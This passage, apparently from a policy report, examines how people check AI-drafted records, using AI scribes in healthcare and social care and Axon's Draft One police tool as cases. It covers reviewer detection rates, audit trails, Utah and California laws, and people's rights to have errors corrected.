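| One-half | 62% | 43% |

If reviewers check as carefully as before, the checker helps both of them. If their own detection halves, the checker still slightly helps the weaker reviewer, but the better one catches fewer omissions than she did without it, because halving her higher detection rate removes more. The single prompt flags more omissions, so with it even the better reviewer would still catch slightly more than she did alone, at 53%, but it also raises more false alarms. These figures assume that people and machines miss different omissions. If they tend to miss the same ones, the gains will be smaller.

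The assumption of halving comes from work on mammograms and prescriptions. A GP who remembers the consultation may rely on the checker less than a radiologist relies on prompts about an ambiguous image, while a caseworker with only a long file to check against may rely on it more. Reviewers may also look less carefully for errors that the checker was not designed to find. If it looks only for omissions, a social worker who sees the label "checked by AI" could easily assume that it covers distortions too.

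Showing the flags only after the reviewer has finished could limit the damage, because she couldn't use them to decide where to look. She may still take less care if she knows that a second check is coming. This order would also let the service measure detection in ordinary work without planting errors. It could run the checker on each draft, hide the flags until the reviewer finishes, have someone remove the false alarms, and calculate what share of the remaining flagged omissions she had already corrected. That rate would cover only the kinds of omission that the checker can find.

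## What an audit trail must keep

An employer can count the errors its reviewers miss only if it has kept something to compare the signed record with. Police reports are a good test of what to keep, because a defence lawyer may challenge one in court years later.

In October 2026, ABC News in Australia reported an error by Draft One, Axon's police report program. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts that the draft said someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error while testing the tool on a past case. Suppose instead that an officer had signed the report and a defence lawyer questioned the sentence a year later.

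### Where the sentence came from

The recording would show that the woman said the opposite, but not how the sentence got into the report. If the transcript left out the word "no", the speech recognition software made the mistake and the language model repeated it. If the transcript is right, the error came later, and the lawyer needs the first draft. If the sentence isn't in that draft, the officer must have added it.

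If the sentence is in the first draft, the model appears to have reversed the woman's answer, but the claim could also have come from the officer, because Draft One includes any details that he narrated or typed beforehand. He might have mentioned threats that he remembered from an earlier visit. According to Axon's guide, the log shows whether an officer supplied such details, but the system does not store the words, so even with the recording, transcript and first draft, nobody could establish whether the claim came from the model or the officer.

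| Item kept | Question it answers | What is uncertain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | What did people say? | Whether the sentence matches the conversation |
| Transcript | What did the software take down? | Whether the error arose in transcription or in drafting |
| Officer's narration or typed details | What did the officer tell the tool? | Whether a claim in the first draft came from the officer |
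| First draft | What did the model write? | Whether the model or the officer wrote the sentence |
| Edits | What did the officer change? | Whether the officer corrected other errors |
| Sign-off log | Who accepted the text, when, and after how long? | Whether the officer had time to read it |

Some of these items can replace others. Comparing the first draft with the signed report shows what changed, so a log of every keystroke adds little. But the recording is a poor substitute for the transcript, because an updated version of the software might correctly transcribe a sentence that the old version got wrong.

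Draft One's log records the user, the footage, and the times when the officer requested the draft and signed it. The time between the request and the signature is the longest the officer can have spent on the draft, although they may have spent much of it on something else. The log also records the incident type, so a supervisor can see whether an officer changed it to get a draft after a request was blocked.

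### Why Draft One kept no first drafts

For more than a year after its launch in April 2024, Draft One did not store its drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, investigated the program in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that when officers pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the window, the draft was lost. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was deliberate, because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

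EFF objects that nobody can then tell whether the officer or the AI is to blame for a false or biased sentence. An officer who lied could blame the software. A police chief also can't count how often officers correct the drafts or look for patterns in the model's errors. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening, which a model might write up as agreement or even a confession.

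Axon replied in a statement to Ars Technica (*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that Draft One mirrors how police have long written reports, saving only the final, approved version. Another Axon employee had pointed out that nobody requires officers using a word processor to save every draft.

The company is right about the custom, but the custom developed when each report had one author, whom a lawyer could question about every sentence. EFF answers that an AI-drafted report combines the work of two parties, Axon and the officer. This seems the better argument, because an officer who can explain changes to his own wording still can't explain why a model wrote that a woman had reported threats.

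Police forces also struggled to identify AI-drafted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because each contained a disclosure, so it could search for the words "draft one". Axon could identify the reports, and in 2024 it exported the data for a Colorado police department that had received a journalist's request. Its 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's users, which should make the task easier.

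Lafayette's police department could also have had searchable reports. Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) reports that Axon told the department in May 2024 that drafts would carry an AI label by default, and added, "You can easily turn this off." The department turned it off. Two months later, a police captain there wrote that he could "almost guarantee" that AI-drafted reports had featured in plea deals. In a plea deal the defendant admits guilt without a trial, so a lawyer may never question the officer about the report. If the draft is also unlabelled, the defence has no reason to ask for the footage.

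### What Utah and California require

Utah was the first state to legislate, with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). California followed with SB 524, whose text appears on a site run by the news organisation CalMatters (2025).

| Requirement | Utah, from May 2025 | California, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content | A set sentence, plus the name of every AI program used |
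| Signature | The author certifies having read and reviewed the record for accuracy | The officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No requirement | The agency keeps it for as long as the report |
| Audit trail | No requirement | The agency records who used the AI and which footage it drew on |

Utah's law covers any law enforcement record, whereas California's covers official reports. But under Utah's law, it could still be impossible to establish where the sentence about threats came from. The defence lawyer would learn from the disclaimer that AI wrote some of the report, and from the certificate who claimed to have checked it, but neither would show which words came from the model.

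Under California's SB 524, the lawyer could compare the first draft with the report. An earlier version of the bill would have made agencies keep every draft, but the first is by far the most useful because the final report already shows the result of the edits. The law's greater weakness is that it does not require agencies to keep what the officer told the tool. It covers programs that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative, but the only draft agencies must keep is one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", a description that is hard to apply when the model has reworked the officer's own words. The law also requires a record of which footage the AI used, but does not itself require agencies to keep the footage.

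When California's governor signed the law, EFF pointed out that Draft One as then designed did not keep what the law required. Axon's guide describes a setting, due in December 2025, that saves the draft as it stood before the officer began editing, but no later version. The guide's May 2026 edition still describes the setting as off by default and available only to American agencies.

An agency can turn the setting on and still lose drafts. If it links drafts to its schedule for deleting evidence, each draft is deleted once all its source footage is gone, even if the report is due to be kept for years longer. Axon advises agencies that keep reports longer than footage not to use that option. Redacting a narrative when part of a case is sealed also deletes the whole original draft, unless someone downloads it first.

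Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* (2026) shows California's law still in force in August 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making each agency publish a list of the safeguards in its AI tools, such as planted errors or a minimum amount of editing, and state whether it required each one, left it off or let staff bypass it. FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), shows that the Senate passed the bill with no votes against, but it died in the House on 6 March.

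Prosecutors can act without a new law. In Connecticut, they imposed a statewide moratorium on AI-drafted reports with the support of the police chiefs, according to the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *Chief State's Attorney's Community Engagement Board Gets Updates on Legislation* (2026). Chief State's Attorney Patrick Griffin was most worried that the software would attribute words to the wrong speaker and that someone could go to prison as a result. A moratorium prevents that error but provides no evidence of how often officers would have caught it.

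Some police lawyers now want better records for the officers' sake. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, who advises police chiefs in Massachusetts, tells agencies to be ready to say who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether they can prove how it was created. An officer who misses an invented fact may look dishonest in court. The AI's first draft could show that he didn't make it up, though it would also show that he failed to remove it.

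### Reasons to delete

Police usually have body camera footage whether or not AI drafts the report, so keeping the first draft adds only a page or two of text to their records. In a GP surgery or a family's home, the recording is often made only so that an AI scribe can write the notes. Keeping it creates a new, sensitive archive of people talking about abortions, drinking or violence at home.

UK data protection law requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it. If the only purpose of a recording is to produce a note, there is a strong case for deleting it once the professional has signed the note. A service that wants to keep recordings for checking has to make that a purpose in its own right, tell people about it and set a time limit, because the chance that recordings may be useful one day is not enough to justify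 keeping them.

People may also say less if they know that a recording will be kept. A mother might tell a social worker that she has started drinking again if she expects only a written note, but not if she thinks the recording could be played in court. Counting errors in the notes would not reveal what she left unsaid. The carers whom Meers and colleagues surveyed already rated privacy much lower when an AI scribe took the notes, even with a careful review, and keeping recordings for longer seems unlikely to reassure them.

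Keeping first drafts can preserve false claims about clients. One social worker interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute deleted an invented passage about suicidal thoughts before it reached the council's system. If the council had kept the first draft, the false claim would still be in a file with the client's name on it. Axon marks stored drafts as AI-generated, and under California law a draft is not the officer's statement. A council would need similar rules, and should store drafts where people making decisions about the client would not come across them.

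Stored drafts can also become evidence in a lawsuit. A court may need that evidence, though Axon's manager presented this as a nuisance to avoid. The worry about lawsuits is more reasonable when a lawyer could use a dozen harmless corrections to make a careful officer look unreliable. Employers who fear this may discourage staff from correcting small errors, which would make the record worse.

A log of how long each person spends on each draft lets managers monitor staff, and a manager could use it to punish people who read slowly as easily as people who don't read at all. Staff who know about the log can also leave a draft open without reading it, so the recorded times may be misleading. Reporting times for a whole team, and opening an individual's log only when someone disputes a record, would be fairer and more informative.

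These objections apply most strongly to recordings and least to the text. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the first draft and the sign-off log for as long as the record, and to delete most recordings after a short fixed period that gives people time to dispute the note. A small random sample of recordings could be kept until auditors have used them.

### Measuring detection from a sample

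Suppose a council sets aside 200 notes and their recordings at random, without telling the social workers which ones. For each note, an auditor who did not write it listens to the recording, lists the errors in the first draft, and checks which remain in the signed version. At the error rate that Fox and colleagues found, the first drafts would contain about 94 errors. If the social workers had corrected 38 of them (40%), the share corrected across all the council's notes would probably be between 31% and 51%.

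Without the first drafts, the auditor would find only the 56 errors left after review. The council could not tell whether the scribe had made many errors and reviewers had corrected most of them, or the scribe had made fewer and reviewers had corrected none.

The 40% reflects both coverage and the detection rate, because some of the surviving errors may be in drafts that nobody read. The sign-off log can help separate the two. If reviewers had signed 50 of the drafts within seconds, and those drafts contained 24 of the errors, all uncorrected, then reviewers would have corrected 38 of the 70 errors in the other 150 drafts, or 54%. That is closer to a true detection rate, though some of those drafts may have sat open unread. The council would then know it had to address the skipped drafts as well as the missed errors.

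Auditors miss errors too, as the clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues did with the source in front of them. If auditors and reviewers overlook the same subtle errors, the detection rate will look better than it is. A second auditor working independently helps estimate how many errors the count is missing. If each auditor finds 60 errors and 45 of them are the same, the second has found three-quarters of the first one's errors. If she also found three-quarters of all the errors, there are about 80, and the two auditors have found 75 of them. The real total is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

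Comparing notes with recordings is slow but manageable. If each GP note took half an hour, 200 would take 100 hours. Hour-long home visits would take much longer to check, so a council might check fewer of them or look only for errors that could change a decision. The council should also let people refuse to have their recordings kept for audit. Those who refuse may have had the most sensitive conversations, so the audit may under-represent the records where an error could do most harm.

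A police force could start sooner because it already has the footage, but an auditor would need to be able to play it. By default, a new user role in Draft One can open transcripts but not the video or audio behind them. Someone with only that access could check a report against the transcript but would miss every speech recognition error.

### Labels and a public register

An audit has to begin with a list of AI-drafted records, which is one practical reason to label them. A label also helps later readers. For example, a hospital doctor who knows that an AI scribe drafted the note of a telephone appointment has reason to doubt the physical examination it describes.

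A label showing only that AI helped write a record will become less useful as more records carry it, and readers may learn to ignore it. It could also make them doubt sound notes as much as flawed ones. A better label would include the tool's name, whether the reviewer was at the meeting, and the date the service will delete the recording. Readers could then judge how much to rely on the review and know how long they have to check a doubtful sentence against the recording. The label should be part of the stored record, not just text in the document, because users of Draft One can delete its header before they submit a report.

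Labels on individual records do little for the public, who rarely see those records. California, for example, exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, according to EFF. Outsiders need information about the tool and how an organisation uses it, which the UK government's register of algorithms is meant to provide. Central government departments have to publish entries there, but councils do not.

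The entry that DBS published for its referral tool shows how such a register can help outsiders examine human checking. Illingworth used it to work out how many cases each caseworker handles and to question whether caseworkers would read the files. Councils use AI scribes for equally serious work, but even the number of councils using them is uncertain.

Extending the duty to councils would take some staff time, and small councils might copy the supplier's description without checking it. Councils could share one description of each product and add only what differs locally. Utah's failed bill is a good model for the local details because it would have required agencies to say which safeguards they had switched off. A council's entry could also say how long it keeps recordings and first drafts, how many signed notes it has compared with recordings, and what share of the errors its staff had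 corrected. If a council left the last two blank, readers would at least know that it relies on a review it has never measured.

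## Whether people can correct what is written about them

A service that never audits its records may still hear about errors from the people those records describe. A patient knows whether a doctor listened to her chest, and whether she or her sister has diabetes. She is in effect a second reviewer, and she knows many of the facts better than the GP does. But she usually sees the record later, if at all, and she cannot change it herself.

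To get an error corrected, a person has to see the record about them, recognise the error, persuade the organisation to fix it, and get every copy updated. Knowing that AI wrote the draft helps, because it gives them a reason to read closely. If people succeeded at each of the four steps 70% of the time, they would correct only 24% of errors.

### Whether patients know about the scribe

Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and published the results in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* Of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Many of those appointments may not have involved a scribe, so the poll can't show how many people had one without knowing it. NHS guidance tells staff to mention a scribe at the start of the session,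 but they don't need the patient's opt-in consent. In the same poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the draft.

Healthwatch England also collected 44 stories that people chose to send in. These show that errors get past doctors and reach patients, but not how often. One patient, a healthcare professional, noticed a misdiagnosis in a summary, and staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

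The Next Web describes other cases from the watchdog's warning besides that of the patient wrongly told they had nerve damage. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another note recorded a doctor advising a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. A patient who remembers the appointment could easily spot the Prozac error, but someone who has never heard of demyelination is much less likely to notice that the word "null" is missing in front of it.

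### What people find when they read their records

People found many errors in their medical records before AI scribes became common. Healthwatch England's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) reports that in March 2025, 23% of 1,800 adults in England said they had noticed something wrong or missing in their records. The question covered whole records, often going back many years, so the figure is a baseline that doesn't depend on AI. Among those who had noticed a problem, 29% said a diagnosed condition was missing and 9% had found a condition they did not have. One in ten said they had received the wrong medication because of an error.

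If that 23% rises as scribes spread, the scribes won't necessarily be the cause, because more people may be looking at their records. A third of 18- to 24-year-olds had noticed a problem, compared with 17% of people over 65, and it seems unlikely that younger people's records are worse. Some of the gaps may not be errors, because the NHS App shows only a summary of the GP record, usually going back no further than November 2023.

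The largest study of patients as reviewers, *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 22,889 patients in the United States who had read at least one of their doctors' notes. About one in five (21.1%) had found what they thought was a mistake, and 42.3% of these considered it serious. One patient noticed that a full pathology report listed three cancerous lymph nodes, while its summary listed two. The physician had read only the summary, and the treatment plan changed after the patient spoke up.

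This isn't a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that patients missed or compared their reports with the records. Bell and colleagues cite estimates that at least half of electronic records contain an error, which suggests that patients overlook many. Only 21.7% of the people invited responded, and they may have been unusually attentive or annoyed.

*Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (Freise, Neves and colleagues, 2021) reports a small survey of people using a London patient portal. In the survey, 12.4% of responses mentioned an error, including a blood glucose result that seemed to belong to someone else. But about a quarter of responses reported difficulty understanding the record, often because of medical terms or the portal's layout.

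All of these surveys concern records written mainly by people. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, a large recent survey of patients whose clinicians used a scribe, did not cover whether the notes seemed accurate to patients. Patients may notice AI errors more often than human ones, because they can easily tell that a conversation about Prozac, for example, never happened. But AI notes read so well that patients may instead miss more of the errors in them.

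### The right to a correction

The UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. According to the ICO, a person can ask any member of staff for a correction, aloud or in writing, without mentioning the law. The organisation has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. It should make a greater effort to check the data if it uses them for significant decisions, and restrict use of the disputed data while it checks.

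Article 16, as reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Right to rectification*, also lets people have incomplete data completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". Whether data counts as incomplete depends on what the organisation uses it for.

The EU's GDPR gives the same right, though member states can restrict it, as Ireland does for some public-interest objectives, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to rectification*. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a refugee in Hungary whom the asylum authority had registered under the wrong gender. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence of the mistake but could not insist on proof of surgery, according to Inside Privacy. Someone disputing an AI scribe's note may have no evidence except their own memory, particularly if the service has deleted the recording.

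The right is much weaker against opinions. In UK law, data is inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Suppose a social worker writes that a mother seemed detached from her baby. The mother may disagree, but the record is still an accurate account of what the social worker thought, and a later reader needs it to understand what the council did next. In *What can I have rectified?*, Gloucestershire County Council therefore promises to make sure a disputed opinion in a social care record is labelled as an opinion, with the name of the person who held it where appropriate. The ICO can make an NHS trust correct a date of birth but not a medical opinion, according to *Rectification Of Inaccuracies Within Medical Records*, an account of a tribunal case by the law firm Nelsons.

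Opinions that rest on false facts are an important exception. If the ICO orders an organisation to correct inaccurate data, it can also order it to correct or erase an opinion that appears to be based on that data, according to the statutory text published by Better Regulation. For example, a man could use this provision to challenge a social worker's view that he is a danger to himself if that view came from a passage about suicidal thoughts that the scribe had invented.

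AI drafts make it harder to tell whose opinion a record contains. If an AI scribe writes "the mother seemed detached" and the social worker signs the note without noticing, the sentence goes on record as the social worker's professional opinion, although she never formed it. The mother then has to dispute it, and her best hope is that the social worker admits the opinion was not hers.

HIPAA, the federal law on health information, gives American patients the right to request amendments to their records. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), does not mention opinions. A provider can refuse if it decides the record is "accurate and complete", if it did not create the record, or if the patient has no right to inspect the record. It has 60 days to act on a request and can extend that once, by 30 days.

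A patient whose request fails can submit a statement of disagreement, and the provider can write a rebuttal. The provider must attach the statement to the record and generally include it, or an accurate summary of it, when disclosing the disputed information. This requirement is stronger than the UK position, where the ICO describes adding a note of the person's challenge as good practice. But readers of the record must still decide whom to believe, and most will probably believe the doctor.

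### An invented diagnosis, a skewed summary and an omitted disclosure

In 2025 Fortune reviewed an AI-processed NHS record that listed a man as having chest pain, likely due to angina, and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. The symptoms, diabetes and drugs were all false. The record also gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

His legal case looks strong. When a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, the ICO expects the record to keep it alongside the right one, because the doctor did make it. No doctor had diagnosed this man with diabetes, so an entry saying one had is factually wrong.

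In practice he might still struggle to get a less absurd record corrected. NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* advises staff handling correction requests to consult the professional who made the entry, and normally not to amend it if that professional says it is correct. This makes the person who missed the error the main judge of whether there is one. A GP who sees hundreds of patients a month may remember nothing about the appointment beyond what is in the note.

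Even if everyone agrees that the entry is false, staff must keep the original readable and add the correction, because other professionals may have relied on the original. This is a good rule for explaining past treatment, but a hurried reader or an AI summariser could read the diabetes entry and miss the correction.

A skewed summary is harder to challenge because it may contain no false fact to correct. In Rickman's study, one woman's three illnesses became "subsequent health complications", which is true. She could ask the council to complete the data by naming the illnesses, and she would have a good argument if it used the summary to decide how much care she needed. But she would have to know that the detail mattered, and her request would fix only her own record, without changing how the tool writes summaries.

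Suppose a woman tells her GP that her partner has threatened her, and the AI scribe leaves this out of the note. She can ask for it to be added, but only if she notices that it is missing. Asking could put her in danger if her partner reads her letters or uses her phone. A correction made months later, after a custody dispute has begun, will probably also carry less weight than a note the GP made at the time.

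| Error | Request under UK or EU law | Request under HIPAA | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diagnosis | Correct a false fact | Amend an inaccurate record | The professional may stand by the note |
| Skewed summary | Complete the data, if the missing detail matters to its use | Amend an incomplete record | Each sentence is true, and the person cannot see the pattern |
| Omitted disclosure | Complete the data, perhaps with a statement | Amend an incomplete record | Noticing the gap, proving the conversation and asking safely |

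### Whether the correction reaches every copy

A UK organisation that corrects a record must tell everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An American provider must make reasonable efforts to tell anyone the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient.

These duties work better for exact copies than for records in which another professional has repeated the error in their own words. MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* (2026) describes a physician assistant on medical leave who found wrong dates for the start of symptoms in AI-written notes about their illness. Other clinicians had already copied the mistakes into later notes, so correcting the first note would not have removed them from the others, and the errors were complicating a claim for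 disability benefit.

Outside organisations may also treat the GP record as final. One person told Healthwatch England that three care homes had based their care on inaccurate GP records. Even when shown hospital letters, staff said they could only write down what the GP records contained.

### Who is least able to get a correction

Health workers seem best placed to find mistakes in the notes about their own care. In the American survey, 30.9% of them had found one, compared with 19.4% of other people. Patients with no more than a high school education were 43% less likely to report a serious mistake than those with a four-year degree, after adjusting for age, health and other factors. Those who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to report one than English speakers. There is no obvious reason why the notes of either group would be more accurate,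 so these patients probably overlooked more errors or felt less able to call them errors.

Scribes may also make more errors about these people. Atiku and Olakotan (2026) collected online comments about AI notes for *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*. One anonymous comment came from a patient with an accent who had been in hospital with severe shingles. The AI had written at length about HIV and how the patient might have caught it, and nobody had corrected it. This is only one comment, but British GPs report a related problem. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of the 141 GPs who used scribes said that errors were more common with several patients or carers in the room. People who need a carer to speak for them may therefore get a worse draft and have less chance of correcting it.

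Children depend on adults to correct their records. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* cites a survey in which 28% of adolescents had found an error in their records, and most of that group did nothing about it. In another study, 56% of parents who found errors in their child's record reported them. In child protection, however, the concern may be about the parent. When a scribe replaced a child's distress at her parents' arguments with remarks about pets, the parents had good reason not to correct the note.

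Someone in a crisis may remember little of the conversation, and may have more urgent things to do than argue about a note. People who do ask for a correction don't always get one. One patient quoted in *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* had been scared and in pain, but was described in the record as disinterested and absent. The patient asked the therapist to remove the description and got no reply.

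People under investigation have the narrowest rights. According to the ICO, police can keep an accurate record of an allegation even if the allegation is unfounded. Suppose Draft One's false sentence about a threat to a woman's life had stayed in the report. To have it removed, the suspect would have to show that she never alleged the threat, not just that he never made it, and he wasn't there when she spoke to the officer. In the United States, the access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) excludes health information compiled for legal proceedings, and a provider can refuse to amend anything the patient has no right to inspect.

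### Reading the note back

Many of these obstacles would be smaller if the professional read the note aloud before the meeting ended. One patient in the study of online access said, "Correcting early is cheap, easy, and not invasive". Patients wouldn't need a portal, a password or the ability to read. The patient and the GP would both still remember the conversation, no copies would have gone out, and the GP could change a word without a formal request.

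Reading a 200-word note aloud takes about 80 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, or 27 minutes for 20 patients, which would use up much of the time a scribe saves. A GP could read out only the diagnosis, medicines, allergies and plan, then ask the patient what is missing. Asking matters because a patient who only hears the note may agree without checking it, just as a tired GP does. Reading aloud also makes the GP go through the text, so the GP reviews more of it and the patient gets a chance to correct it.

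Patients seem willing to take part. *Patients Contributing to Visit Notes* reports that in the first American study of open notes, 60% of patients wanted to comment on their notes and 35% wanted to approve them. About a third of primary care doctors accepted comments, but few thought patients should approve the content. That reluctance is reasonable for a doctor's opinions, but much less so for what patients said about their own tablets.

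Some parts of a note are unsafe to read out. A social worker can't share her suspicion of neglect with the parent she suspects, and a GP shouldn't read out a disclosure of abuse in front of the patient's partner. An interpreter's mistake could also go unnoticed, since the same interpreter would translate the note back. A patient can't confirm a test result she has never seen.

Later correction is therefore still necessary, for instance when a patient gets home and finds that the dose on the packet differs from the one in the letter. But it is slow. Getting a care assessment corrected can take a month, and a council could refuse a care package a week after the assessment.

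None of these studies shows how many errors a read-back would catch. Researchers could test this in mock appointments by planting errors in the draft notes and having GPs read half of the drafts aloud to the actors playing patients. Software may write a file summary long after any meeting, so before making a decision, a service could instead send the person a plain list of the facts it intends to rely on. It would have to leave out anything that could endanger someone or damage an investigation, so the people with the most at stake might still see fewer of these facts than others would.
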